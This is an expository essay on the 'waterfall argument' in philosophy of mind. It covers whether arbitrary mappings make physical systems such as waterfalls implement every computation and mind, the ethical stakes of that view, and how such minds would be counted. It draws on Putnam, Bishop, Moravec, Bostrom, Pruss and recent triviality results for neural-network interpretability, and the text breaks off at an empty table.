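# The Moral Status of Waterfalls Under Arbitrary Computational Interpretation

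## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The waterfall argument in the philosophy of mind concerns what it takes for a physical thing to perform a computation. Many philosophers hold that a mind is a computation that a brain carries out, and that anything else carrying out the same computation would have the same mind. But a computation is an abstract object, like a number, and the mathematics of computation does not settle when a physical thing is performing one. If it is enough that some rule matches the thing's states with the steps of the computation, then the molecules of a waterfall perform every computation, including the ones that make up minds. In the ethical form of the argument, some of these minds would be in agony and others in bliss, and their joys and pains together might outweigh those of all humans and animals.

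Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Performing the right computation is enough for having experiences, whatever the material.
2. A physical system performs a computation if there is any mapping, however contrived, under which the system's states follow the steps of the computation. (A mapping is a rule that assigns physical states to the states of a computation.)
3. For every computation and every physical system with enough going on inside it, there is such a mapping.
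4. A being whose experiences feel good or bad matters morally for its own sake.
5. Welfare adds up across beings.

Therefore the welfare in waterfalls may exceed that of all humans and animals.

Premises 2 and 3 together imply that a waterfall performs every computation. Philosophers call this claim unlimited pancomputationalism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*. Premise 1 then implies that the waterfall has experiences, and premises 4 and 5 give those experiences moral weight. The conclusion contains a "may" because the premises don't settle how many minds to count or whether those minds feel more pain or more pleasure.

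The waterfall as a whole need not feel anything. Its relation to its minds would be roughly that of a computer to the programs it runs, and one computer can run several programs. Shagrir reports in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that even the philosopher David Chalmers, a leading critic of premise 2, accepts that one piece of matter could have more than one mind.

### Performing a computation

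Premise 1 is usually called computational functionalism, the view that having certain experiences consists in performing the right computation, or at least that performing it guarantees them. In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec gives one reason to believe it. He imagines doctors replacing the damaged parts of a brain with simulations that do the same job, until the whole person lives on as a program in a simulated world. Events in that world follow the program's logic, so they go the same way whether the computer runs fast, slowly or with long pauses, and whether it stores its data as charges on chips or as marks on a tape. If none of this makes a difference to the person inside, then the computation seems to be what matters for their experiences.

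The waterfall argument needs only the claim that the right computational structure "suffices for the possession of a mind". Chalmers, whom Shagrir quotes here, calls this the computational sufficiency thesis. The argument would still apply even if other things had minds for reasons unrelated to computation. It also applies whether the structure guarantees a mind by logic or, as Chalmers thinks in the case of conscious experience, by a law of nature.

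Much of the debate concerns finite automata, which are very simple abstract computing machines. A finite automaton has finitely many states and a table of which state follows which. More elaborate ones also take inputs and give outputs. For example, an automaton could have two states, 0 and 1, and a table in which 0 is followed by 1 and 1 is followed by 0. A run is one actual sequence of states, such as 0101.

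Implementation is the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation when the system performs that computation. The earliest well-known account of it comes from papers that the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s, and later writers call it the simple mapping account. On this account a system performs a computation when two conditions hold:

- There is a mapping from the system's physical states to the states of the computation.
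- Whenever the computation goes from state s₁ to state s₂, a system in a physical state that maps onto s₁ goes next into one that maps onto s₂.

Physical quantities such as temperature vary continuously, so a system has far more physical states than an automaton has abstract ones. The mapping therefore usually assigns a group of physical states to each abstract state, or includes only a few physical states.

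The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the simple mapping account with a rock in the early morning sun. The rock warms from temperature T to T+1, then to T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to the state 0, and T+1 and T+3 to the state 1, the rock passes through 0101 and, on this account, has performed the computation of the two-state automaton. The second condition concerns only what the rock in fact did that morning, so it holds even though the same rock at temperature T in the evening might have cooled instead.

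Premise 2, or "liberal mapping," is the view that a mapping like this one is enough. "Restricted mapping" is any view that sets further conditions, for example that one physical state must cause the next, or that the system would have followed the automaton's table if it had started in another state.

There is a case for liberal mapping, though it looks odd when the example is a rock. Engineers choose freely what the states of their machines stand for. Brian Tomasik, on his website *Reducing Suffering*, gives the example of a device that takes the binary strings 0001 and 0001 and returns 0010. On the ordinary reading, it has added 1 and 1 to get 2. But it has turned 8 and 8 into 4 if the digits are read from right to left, and 14 and 14 into 13 if the meanings of 0 and 1 are swapped. This one operation doesn't determine which reading is correct, though a longer series of operations would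 narrow the choice.

Moravec adds that there is no obvious point at which a decoding becomes too complicated to count. A decoding that is impractical today may be easy with a faster computer, and people who dismiss a foreign language as gibberish are often wrong. He therefore proposes accepting every decoding that is mathematically possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the lack of a sharp boundary does not show that the two ends of a scale are the same.

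Liberal mapping is easy to confuse with two weaker claims. The first is that scientists can simulate rivers and planetary systems on a computer. This is true, but it does not imply that a river computes anything. The second is that every physical system performs some computation. Chalmers accepts this but rejects premise 2, which is consistent because the computation may be trivial. A rock implements an automaton with a single state, and nobody thinks such an automaton is enough for a mind.

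### Two senses of "liberal"

The word "liberal" already had a use in this literature. In "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978), the philosopher Ned Block distinguished liberal from chauvinist functionalism by what each accepts as inputs and outputs. As Tomasik restates it, a chauvinist functionalist requires inputs and outputs of a certain type, and might count only nerve signals as inputs and only movements of an animal's body as outputs. A liberal functionalist allows any inputs and outputs, so long as the logical structure of the computation stays the same. To illustrate where this might lead, Block used the economy of Bolivia, whose flows of money could in principle take on the structure of a mind.

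A functionalist can be liberal about inputs and outputs, as Block uses the term, without accepting liberal mapping. They may count a digital emulation of a human being, with no nerves or limbs, as a mind and still require that its internal states cause one another in the right way, so they have no reason to find minds in waterfalls.

Chauvinism combined with liberal mapping also excludes the waterfall, since a waterfall has no eyes or hands. But Putnam pointed out that any object with the right physical inputs and outputs would then implement every automaton that produces those outputs from those inputs. As Shagrir explains, the object's internal workings would no longer distinguish one mind from another, and functionalism would collapse into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is a matter of outward behaviour. Functionalists had offered their theory as an improvement on behaviourism,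 so restricting inputs and outputs alone is an unattractive solution for them.

### Moral patients and sums of welfare

Premises 4 and 5 belong to ethics. A moral patient is a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, illustrates the standard view that humans and dogs are moral patients and cups are not. Damage to a cup may matter to its owner, but not for the cup's own sake.

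According to premise 4, good or bad feeling is sufficient for being a moral patient. This idea has a long history in writing about animals, from Jeremy Bentham's question "Can they suffer?" to Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975). Philosophers disagree about whether such feeling is also necessary. Chalmers thinks it isn't. He imagines "philosophical Vulcans", who perceive, think and pursue projects but never feel pleasure or pain, and judges that it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. But he doesn't doubt that such feeling is sufficient, which is all the argument requires.

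It would be hard to make an exception for minds in waterfalls. If premise 1 is true, a mind that performs the computation of a human being in pain has the same pain. Chalmers distinguishes full moral status, which ordinary humans have, from partial status, which dogs have on a standard view. Anyone who discounts the pain of the waterfall's minds by giving them only partial status needs a reason other than how the pain feels.

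The adding in premise 5, called aggregation, is familiar from utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if it brings about the greatest total welfare. Tomasik suggests, for illustration, that a minute of drowning might have a value of −50 and a minute of burning alive a value of −400. On those figures, eight people drowning for a minute is as bad as one person burning for a minute. When values are added this way, a large enough number of minds can outweigh almost anything, and liberal mapping supplies such numbers. An ethics based on duties to particular individuals, without totals, would not rank waterfalls above humanity in this way, but it would still have to explain why nobody owes anything to the minds in the water.

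### Where the replies attack

Most authors who discuss the argument treat it as a reductio ad absurdum. They take it as obvious that rocks and waterfalls have no minds and conclude that one of the premises is false. They rarely reject premise 3, because it is almost trivially true when there are no limits on mappings. They disagree about whether to reject premise 1, that computation is enough for experience, or premise 2, that any mapping is enough for computation.

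| Reply | What it does to the argument |
|---|---|
| A system must have the right causes and would-have-beens | Denies premise 2 |
| The interpretation, and not the waterfall, does the computing | Denies premise 2 |
| Contrived mappings count for less | Makes premise 2 a matter of degree, so that most of the minds add little to the sum in premise 5 |
| Computation is not enough for experience | Denies premise 1 |
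| A second run of the same mind adds no further experience | Limits premise 5 |

Chalmers and the philosopher Jack Copeland keep the notion of computation but set stricter conditions on which mappings count. Putnam and John Searle instead used the ease of mapping to argue against computational theories of mind. The two sides often agree that liberal mapping and functionalism together have absurd consequences, so pointing to the absurdity does little to decide between them.

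A few people accept much of the conclusion. Moravec wrote that, with the right book of interpretations, the jostling of atoms in a rock is the working of a complex, self-aware mind. He held this view while granting that common sense "screams" against it. Tomasik regards computations as relative to an interpretation, but he wants to weight the interpretations and give contrived ones less weight. This would give less weight to the complicated minds in the waterfall. It would still leave a great deal of weight on very simple computations, which occur everywhere in physics, and he mentions the option of accepting that these dominate in ethical importance.

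### From a pail of water to the ethics of waterfalls

The philosopher Ian Hinckfuss put forward the earliest recorded version of the argument in discussion in 1978, and William Lycan reported it in print in 1981. Hinckfuss imagined a clear plastic pail of spring water standing in the sun. Convection currents run through the water, bacteria breed in it, and its molecules move even more frantically. He asked whether all this activity might, by chance, "realize a human program for a brief period". If it did, a functionalist would have to accept that the water was briefly the body of a conscious being. Almost any object is as active as the pail at the molecular scale, so functionalism seems to lead toward the conclusion that minds are nearly everywhere.

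Hinckfuss's pail depends on luck, and a functionalist could answer that the odds against it are enormous. In 1988 Putnam removed the need for luck by proving that every ordinary open system, meaning one that its surroundings can affect, implements every finite automaton without inputs and outputs. He was arguing against the account of implementation he had proposed in the 1960s. Searle argued in 1990 and again in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, and that computation exists only relative to an observer. From 2002 the British computer scientist Mark Bishop used a version of Putnam's construction to argue that no machine has experiences merely because of the program it runs. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave the argument the name "the waterfall argument" in 2011, while trying to refute it. Searle had earlier mentioned a waterfall, along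 with a thermostat and a pocket calculator, as producing "intelligent behavior" under some description.

These authors were mainly asking what a mind is. Moravec was among the first to ask what the position would imply about how people should act, in an essay first published in the magazine *Telepolis* (Moravec 1996). In the 1998 version, he concedes that the position seems to have "scary moral implications". In *Interpretations, subjectivity*, a message to an internet mailing list, Moravec (1999) traces his interest in interpretations to his book *Mind Children*. He was answering Wei Dai, another contributor, who had objected that there is a fact about what it feels like to be somebody else, even though outsiders cannot know it. If Dai is right, a system does not have many experiences just because outsiders can interpret it in many ways.

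Tomasik then asked how good or bad a physical system's experiences are if it has many interpretations at once. In an exchange with Jessica Taylor on the Effective Altruism Forum, another participant raised the same problem, complaining that one mapping makes a physical system a simulation of a sleepy cat, another makes it a simulation of the suffering of five holocausts, and there is no principled way to choose between them. Taylor proposed that the system contains the computation only if the system would have behaved differently had the computation gone differently.

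## How a mapping finds a mind in a waterfall

Putnam gave the best-known proof of a claim like premise 3 in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). His theorem, which covers automata without inputs and outputs, is that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". "Realization" is his word for implementation, and ordinary open systems include rocks, cups of tea and waterfalls.

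### Putnam's construction

The construction begins with what Putnam calls the maximal state of a system, meaning its physical makeup in perfect detail. The maximal state of a waterfall includes the position and speed of every molecule. Putnam assumes that an ordinary open system is never in the same maximal state twice. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the remaining steps:

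1. Choose a period of time and divide it into as many intervals as the automaton has steps. Putnam takes the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07.
2. Collect all the maximal states that the system passes through in the first minute and call the collection s₁. Do the same for the other minutes, up to s₇.
3. Write down the states that the automaton should pass through. Putnam's example alternates between two states, so its run is ABABABA.
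4. For each state of the automaton, take the minutes in which the automaton should be in that state, and join the physical states of those minutes with "or". A is then "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and B is "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".

Logicians call an "or" statement a disjunction, so A and B are called disjunctive states. The system is in A whenever it is in any of the four physical states on A's list. Since it passes through s₁ to s₇ in order, it goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton's table requires.

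The same steps work for an automaton of any size. Let q₁, q₂, …, qₙ be the automaton's run and p₁, p₂, …, pₙ the physical states of the system at n successive moments. The mapping f assigns the first to the first, the second to the second, and so on:

f(pₖ) = qₖ for every k from 1 to n.

Whenever the automaton goes from qₖ to qₖ₊₁, the system goes from pₖ to pₖ₊₁, so the two runs match at every step. A mind would need far more than seven steps. If simulating a minute of someone's brain took a billion steps, we would divide a minute of the waterfall into a billion moments and proceed as before.

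### The physical assumptions

Putnam calls his assumption that systems never repeat themselves the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior. Without it, the mapping could be ambiguous. If the water were in exactly the same state in the second and third minutes, that state would count as both B and A, but an automaton can be in only one state at a time. Putnam argues that the principle is true of ordinary objects because they receive electromagnetic and gravitational signals from natural clocks, such as the solar system or decaying atoms, that affect them differently at every moment. He does not claim that it is a law of nature.

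His second assumption, the Principle of Continuity, is that electromagnetic and gravitational fields have no sudden jumps, except possibly at a finite or countably infinite set of points. Putnam needs it to argue that the system's being in A causes it to go into B. He imagines combining the inside of a system as it was at eleven o'clock with its surface as it was at twelve. The clock signals on the surface would then correspond to twelve and those just beneath it to eleven, so the fields would jump along the whole surface, which the principle rules out. The conditions on the surface at a given time are therefore compatible with only one state of the inside. Someone who knew that the system was in A, and knew the laws of nature and the conditions on the surface from then on, could calculate that it would go into B.

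Putnam regards this as enough for causation because he takes his notion of a cause from mathematical physics. Chrisley, in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*, quotes Putnam's example of a man named Smith, whose face twitches as he drops a stone on a glass. Suppose only two courses of events are possible, one with both the twitch and the stone and one with neither. Then we can predict the broken glass from the twitch as well as from the stone, and the equations don't distinguish between them. Chrisley replies that a notion on which the twitch causes the breakage isn't a notion of causation at all. Chalmers also rejects this part of the proof, partly because the calculation relies on surface conditions during the later minute.

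Chrisley also doubts the principle of non-repetition. The signals from two clocks might cancel each other out, and some systems might flip back and forth between two states each time a signal arrives. No unambiguous mapping could make such a system follow a cycle of three states. He adds that Putnam's physics ignores quantum theory. But these doubts weaken the theorem's claim to cover every system more than they weaken the waterfall argument. Chalmers accepts the principle for the sake of argument, and points out that a theorem about all systems that never repeat would still be a strong result. Turbulent water seems very unlikely to return to exactly the same arrangement of molecules, so the narrower theorem is probably enough for a waterfall.

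### Two minds in six moments

Suppose a waterfall passes through six different physical states, p₁ to p₆, in six successive moments. We want to find two automata in it, one that alternates between states A and B and another that cycles through states C, D and E.

For the first automaton, let A be "p₁ or p₃ or p₅" and let B be "p₂ or p₄ or p₆". For the second, let C be "p₁ or p₄", let D be "p₂ or p₅" and let E be "p₃ or p₆". The runs then match:

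| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the water | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p₅ | p₆ |
| Two-state cycle | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Three-state cycle | C | D | E | C | D | E |

Bishop (2004), in *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds*, uses the same grouping to find a three-state cycle in a cup of tea.

If liberal mapping is true, the water implements both automata at once. In the fourth moment it is in state B of the first and state C of the second, which is consistent because these are states of different machines. Suppose the two-state cycle stands in for a mind in agony and the three-state cycle for a mind in bliss. Both cycles are far too simple to be minds, but we could use the same method for automata that are complex enough, if there are any. The water would then implement a mind in agony and a mind in bliss during the same six moments.

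We can't get the second mind by renaming the first automaton's states. If we write "joy" where we had written "pain", we still have the same automaton, because an automaton is defined by which state follows which. Bishop (2009), in *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain*, makes a related point with Alan Turing's example of a wheel that clicks round through three positions. We can let the first position stand for any of the machine's three states. As long as we assign the other two positions to match, the machine goes through the same sequence and does the same thing. According to premise 1, the computation fixes the experience. Renaming the states doesn't change the computation, so it can't turn pain into joy. If the two minds feel different, they must have different transition structures.

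The two cycles in the table have different structures. One returns to its starting state after two steps and the other after three, so renaming the states cannot turn one into the other. The mappings therefore group the states of the water differently. In the three-state mapping, p₁ and p₄ count as the same state, and p₁ and p₃ count as different states. In the two-state mapping, the reverse is true. If any mapping is acceptable, we can group the six states however we like, and this freedom is what makes the construction so powerful. The number of possible groupings rises steeply with the number of moments.

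### Machines with inputs

Most minds respond to the world, and most programs take inputs. Their next state depends on the input as well as the present state, which is a problem for Putnam's proof. He accepts that we can't map inputs and outputs as freely as inner states, since an object that never prints anything, for example, is not a printer. For systems that take inputs, he therefore claims only that any object with the right inputs and outputs also has the right inner states.

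Putnam's view would be surprising if it were true. Chalmers compares two machines. The first outputs zero whatever number it receives. The second does a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. They produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so on Putnam's view anything that implements the first machine also implements the second, including every step of its calculation.

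Searle's claim about his wall and WordStar, which Shagrir calls "somewhat similar" to Putnam's, also faces the problem of inputs. Searle gave a much less detailed argument than Putnam, though he required, as Chrisley reports, that the wall be "sufficiently complex". A word processor responds differently to different keystrokes, and Putnam's theorem for automata without inputs doesn't show that a wall can do this. It could show at most that the wall passes through the states of WordStar in one session, with one particular series of keystrokes.

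Bishop bases his argument on the more modest claim that, over a limited period, a cup of tea passes through the same sequence of states as one program running on one known input. He does not try to show that the tea implements every automaton.

Turing's wheel shows why knowing the input helps. The wheel's input is a brake. If the wheel starts in Q1 and the brake is off for two clicks, its run is Q1, Q2, Q3. If the brake is on for two clicks, its run is Q1, Q1, Q1. A full description of the machine has to include both possibilities. But if we know what the brake does at each click, only one sequence of states is possible, and the machine behaves like an automaton without inputs.

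A digital computer is more complicated, but Bishop treats it in the same way. He combines the contents of its memory and the state of its program into a single state of the whole machine. He then removes the branches that the program won't take on the known input and writes out each loop as a sequence of steps. A program that goes through Q1, Q2 and Q3 three times becomes a sequence of nine steps. We can now use Putnam's construction to map this sequence onto the states of the tea.

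Bishop applies this to a robot whose makers believe that running its program makes it happy. If passing through a certain sequence of states is enough to make the robot happy, then the tea is happy too, because it passes through the same sequence. Every open physical system would have happiness and every other experience a program could have. Bishop finds this absurd and so rejects the claim about the robot.

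One objection is that we can make the mapping only afterwards, once we know the input. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said "this is not science" about a similar mapping of Searle's. In reply, Bishop imagines running the robot twice from the same starting state with the same input, which we know in advance only for the second run. The robot is deterministic, so it goes through the same states both times, and our knowing the input in advance can hardly change what it feels.

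This reply answers only half of the objection, because the mapping also depends on what the tea does. Bishop supplies that information by imagining a "Tea God" who knows the tea's initial state and boundary conditions and can calculate all its future states from them. Chalmers presses a more serious objection, that a mind needs the branches Bishop removes, even if it never takes them.

### Tables, clocks and molecules

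Moravec allows even more freedom than Putnam. His mappings go from the states of a physical process to views of a simulated world, meaning what an observer of that world would see. Programs often do this, for example when they turn the numbers in a weather simulation into pictures of clouds. In principle, a gigantic lookup table could do the same by listing a view for every possible state of the process. Moravec points out that for any process, even the passage of time, and any sequence of views, there is a table that turns the process into those views.

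Moravec's simplest example is a clock. Suppose that someone has a book describing a complex world, with one entry for each tick. When interpreted using this book, the clock simulates that world. Moravec adds that we don't really need the clock, since we could read the book at whatever pace we like. This makes it hard to believe that the clock contributes much to the simulation. Moravec concludes instead that the simulated world exists in its own right, as Plato thought numbers do, and that the clock and the book are just ways of looking at it.

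Moravec also accounts for inputs. Some old textbooks sent the reader to one page after answer A and to another after answer B. A large enough book of this kind could contain a response to every possible series of inputs. It would have to be vastly longer than Bishop's mapping, which covers a single series, but someone could interact with the simulated world by looking up the right pages.

Tomasik describes a smaller and more concrete case on the website Reducing Suffering. He uses a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape divided into squares. His machine uses only three squares, so five numbers describe it at any moment: the contents of the three squares, the position of the reading head, and the machine's internal state. He pairs each number with a gas molecule and follows the five molecules over three moments. At each moment, a molecule's location stands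 for the value of its number. For instance, if the third molecule is at the point (2.402347, 4.12384, 0.283001), that means the third square contains a 0.

The gas then implements three steps of the Turing machine in the weak sense of the simple mapping account. Unlike the states in Putnam's construction, the machine's state here has several parts, each with its own molecule. Still, the mapping needs fifteen separate stipulations, one for each molecule at each moment, to cover just three steps.

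Tomasik quotes Paul Almond's more extreme suggestion that a single electron could implement any algorithm under a sufficiently complex interpretation. Tomasik isn't convinced, because implementation usually requires each computational state to have its own physical state. An electron that stays in one state cannot stand for different steps of the algorithm unless we change the mapping along the way. This limit doesn't apply to Moravec's book when he lets us read it without the clock.

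### Any algorithm in any neural network

Computer scientists have recently found a similar result for neural networks, which are programs made up of layers of simple numerical units. Researchers often want to know which algorithm a network uses to solve a task, and one way to find out is to test for causal abstraction. The researcher proposes an algorithm and a mapping from the network's inner states to the algorithm's variables. She then runs the network on one input, but replaces part of its inner state with what that part would have been on a different input. If the output changes as it would when the matching variables in the algorithm are replaced, this is evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

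This is a much stricter test than any that Putnam's construction has to pass, because it concerns what the network would do if its inner states were different. Nevertheless, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it is trivial if researchers place no limits on how complicated the mapping may be. Given five assumptions, every network passes the test for every algorithm. The assumptions are, informally:

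- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different inner states, in every layer.
- Every layer has, for each possible output, some inner state that would lead to it.
- The network's units can be grouped to match the order of the steps in the algorithm, which usually just requires a big enough network.
- The network already solves the task.

The second assumption plays much the same role as Putnam's principle that systems never repeat themselves. If every input leaves a distinct inner state, a mapping can interpret each state in whatever way is needed. The fifth assumption limits "every algorithm" to algorithms with the same outputs as the network. The result therefore resembles Putnam's claim about machines with inputs and outputs, and it gives no reason to think that a waterfall, which doesn't solve the task, would pass.

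Sutter and colleagues also searched for such mappings in practice, including in networks that violated the fifth assumption. In one task, a language model is given a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and it must answer "Juana". They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The smallest models never learned the task. But with a flexible enough mapping, a simple algorithm for the task fitted models of all sizes perfectly, even when their parameters were random. A second task was to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both. There, the most complex mapping reached over 80% accuracy on a random network. Linear mappings, which are much simpler, came close to a perfect fit for the language model only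 when it was fully trained.

The flexible mapping probably supplies much of the algorithm for picking out Juana, since it is hard to believe that a random network has one. Sutter and colleagues note that allowing only linear mappings would avoid the trivial result, but that networks may not store all their information linearly. They see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping should be.

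Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the theorem to the debate about Putnam and call it an even stronger triviality argument. Philosophers had hoped that adding causal and counterfactual conditions would prevent triviality, but the theorem shows that a test with such conditions is still trivial. Geiger and colleagues also write that Sutter's team could not learn the required mappings even with powerful methods. That is true for one algorithm in the main experiments, but the mappings learned for others were almost perfect.

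Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept that these networks implement all the algorithms in question. But they argue that not every such claim is a good explanation of what a network does, because a good explanation should help us predict what happens in new cases. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the pairs match, meaning that both contain identical items or both contain different ones. If we think she is using a general method for comparing pairs, we will expect her to succeed with arrows too. A mapping contrived to fit the shapes and faces might give us no basis for predicting how she will do with arrows.

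### A labelling of one past run

Putnam's construction has the same weakness. In the waterfall example, the two-state automaton should be in A at the seventh moment. But the water will be in a new state, p₇, and the mapping covers only p₁ to p₆, so we can't use it to predict what the water will do. After the seventh moment we can add p₇ to the list for A, and the water will again have followed the automaton. We could have done this whatever the water had done. Chrisley calls such descriptions post hoc. We can guarantee that the water will be in A at some future time only if we leave open which physical state will count as A.

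An engineer, by contrast, chooses her mapping before she switches the machine on. In a common type of circuit that Bishop mentions, zero volts stands for "false" and five volts for "true". With the mapping fixed, she can use the program to predict the voltages for inputs she has never tried, and her predictions can be wrong.

Bishop's Tea God could also write a mapping in advance, since he knows which states the tea will pass through. But he would have to work out those states from the physics of the tea and then label them with the states of the automaton, so the automaton would not help him predict anything.

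The constructions prove that we can label one past run of a system so that it matches the run of any automaton without inputs, provided that the system never repeats itself. Such a match does very little to explain what the system does, but it is less obvious that it is too little for a mind. If being in pain consists in passing through certain states, then a pain that lasted from 12:00 to 12:07 did not depend on whether anyone could predict what would happen at 12:08. A defender of liberal mapping can say the same about pain in a waterfall.

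## Counting the minds and adding up their welfare

If liberal mapping is true and a waterfall implements every automaton, the number of minds in it varies enormously depending on how we count them.

### Machines, names and runs

Automata without inputs are the easiest to count. With n states, the table has n rows, and the next state in each row can be any of the n states, so there are nⁿ possible tables. The automaton can also start in any of its n states, which makes nⁿ × n cases in total.

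A machine with three states has 27 possible transition tables and three possible starting states, which makes 81 cases. Under Putnam's construction, six moments of the waterfall match all 81. For a machine with ten states, the same six moments match 100 billion cases.

Many of these are the same machine under other names. If we count cases that differ only in the names of their states as one, the 81 cases shrink to 15. Some of the 15 differ only in rows the machine never uses. For example, a three-state machine that alternates between A and B never reaches C, so the row for C has no effect on the run. If we ignore unused rows, only six runs remain: AAAAAA, ABBBBB, ABABAB, ABCCCC, ABCBCB and ABCABC. The hundred billion ten-state cases shrink to 16 runs of this length.

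The waterfall argument has trouble distinguishing agony from bliss if computational states are just labels. A minute of human experience presumably never returns to exactly the same state, so a minute of agony is a run q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on without repeats, and a minute of bliss is the same run under other names. If the two minutes feel different, the computation must involve more than the order of its states. The difference could lie in the rows of the state table that the run doesn't use, or the states could have parts, as the state of a simulated brain has a value for each neuron.

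Under liberal mapping, we can assign a state with parts to each physical state of the water, which makes the number of matching sequences grow even faster. For example, ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible settings, so six moments of the waterfall can match about 10¹⁸ different sequences.

We can also change what we treat as the system. Any collection of the waterfall's molecules is a physical system too, and forty molecules form over a trillion collections. We can also choose different moments. There are about 10³³ ways to choose six moments out of a million, and if time is continuous, we can divide a minute as finely as we like. There is therefore no limit to the number of mappings, and if every mapping counts as a separate mind, there is no limit to the number of minds.

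### One experience or two

Suppose we find the same mind in the upper half of a waterfall and again in the lower half. There might be twice as much experience, or one experience with two physical bases. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification, and discusses them using two brains that are identical atom for atom.

Bostrom defends duplication. He imagines someone deciding whether to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so pain gives us no reason not to make it. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists elsewhere.

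The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks likely. Random processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. If unification were true, nobody could add a pain or a pleasure to the world, and Bostrom takes this as a reason to reject unification. A contributor to an internet mailing list, signing as Bruno, called this reasoning "wishful thinking" in 2008. He thought that ethics could survive even if every experience occurs, because some histories would still be rarer than others.

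Bostrom also has an argument against unification that doesn't rely on ethics, which makes it harder to dismiss as wishful thinking. The cosmic background radiation measures about 2.7 K. In an infinite universe, some observers will mistakenly read 3.1 K, but they will be rare, which is why a reading of 2.7 K is good evidence. If unification is true, each precise experience exists exactly once. There are presumably as many possible experiences of reading 3.1 K as of reading 2.7 K, so neither reading is more common and neither is evidence of the actual temperature. Anyone who gives up such evidence also gives up the measurements that suggested the universe is infinite.

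If liberal mapping is true, a bucket of water is like Bostrom's infinite universe, since every possible brain state occurs in it under some mapping. But his argument that duplication explains how we learn from measurements does not apply to the bucket, because it requires accurate readings to outnumber mistaken ones. In the bucket, both kinds of reading have an unlimited number of mappings, and neither outnumbers the other unless some mappings count for more. Under unification, the count is at least definite, because each possible experience exists once. So someone who believes that everything implements every computation has a reason to prefer unification, despite its odd consequences.

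If Unification is true, the waterfall argument implies that Niagara Falls contains no more experience than a cup of tea. All human experiences would also occur in the tea, so the tea's total welfare would already include humanity's.

Duplication requires a way to tell when there are two minds. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a simulated mind in a simulated world. We draw an imaginary plane lengthwise through each wire, so that no current crosses it. We then slide a thin insulator into the plane and pull the halves apart, which leaves two computers running the same mind. The imaginary plane changes nothing, and pulling the halves apart only moves them, so Bostrom concludes that the second mind appears when the insulator goes in. Before the insulator was there, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, current would have flowed through the lower half instead.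 Afterwards, the halves are independent and could process different inputs.

Some people doubt that the insulator adds any experience, because a person made of those wires wouldn't notice it. Tomasik mentions this doubt in *Which Computations Do I Care About?* but doesn't find it decisive, since there is no law that the amount of consciousness must stay constant.

If Bostrom is right about the insulator, believers in liberal mapping can't simply borrow his way of counting, because two mappings of the same water don't divide it into two parts that could act independently. Bostrom also considers the view that a system must be fairly reliable to implement a computation at all. He imagines a computer whose parts follow their rules only with a certain probability, but which goes through every step of a mind's program by luck. There is no plausible point at which making the parts less reliable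 would suddenly end the experience, so he proposes that its quantity shrinks gradually. A lucky run might produce 0.85 of a mind. Any pain would feel the same, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do. If the parts were completely random, there would be no experience. The waterfall would be close to zero, since nothing about the water makes it likely to follow the program.

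Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, argues that functionalism gives the wrong count even for ordinary copies. He describes a mind, as functionalists understand it, as a system of boxes that pass signals to one another. Suppose the universe contains one mind, A, and we make an exact copy, A*, far away. We can treat each box in A and its copy in A* as a single larger box. When both are in the same state, the larger box is in that state too, and when they differ, it is broken. The larger boxes form a system with the same history as A, so under functionalism this system is also a mind, which makes three minds where there should be two. By the same reasoning, three identical brains would make seven minds and ten would make 1,023, one for every group of one or more brains.

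A functionalist could object that the larger system isn't one thing, because nothing connects its halves. Pruss replies by tying the inputs of A and A* together, so that both always receive the same signals, and doing the same with their outputs. It is then hard to deny that A and A* form a single system, but tying two people's nerves together in this way surely wouldn't create a third person.

The functionalist could instead accept unification and say there is only one mind. Pruss answers that the two copies might have different experiences tomorrow, in which case there would clearly be two minds. The number of minds today shouldn't depend on what happens tomorrow.

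Pruss also imagines a machine in which every part has a double, and imagines cutting the links between the doubles one at a time. He thinks it would be arbitrary to say that one mind becomes two after any particular number of cuts. Calling the number vague doesn't help, because the extra mind either thinks the same sophisticated thoughts as A or doesn't think at all. Bostrom discusses a similar case and disagrees. He thinks fragments of a second stream of experience appear as larger parts of the circuit become independent. This is a reasonable answer to the question about cuts, but it doesn't explain why the two machines together would no longer form a mind of their own.

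### Other minds in the same machine

Pruss's extra minds all have the same history as the original. Shagrir describes a machine whose minds could have different experiences at the same time. He starts with an electronic gate that has two inputs and one output. The output is above 5 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, below 2.5 volts if both inputs are below 2.5 volts, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. What the gate computes depends on which voltages we count as 1:

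| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | If 1 means above 5 volts | If 1 means above 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
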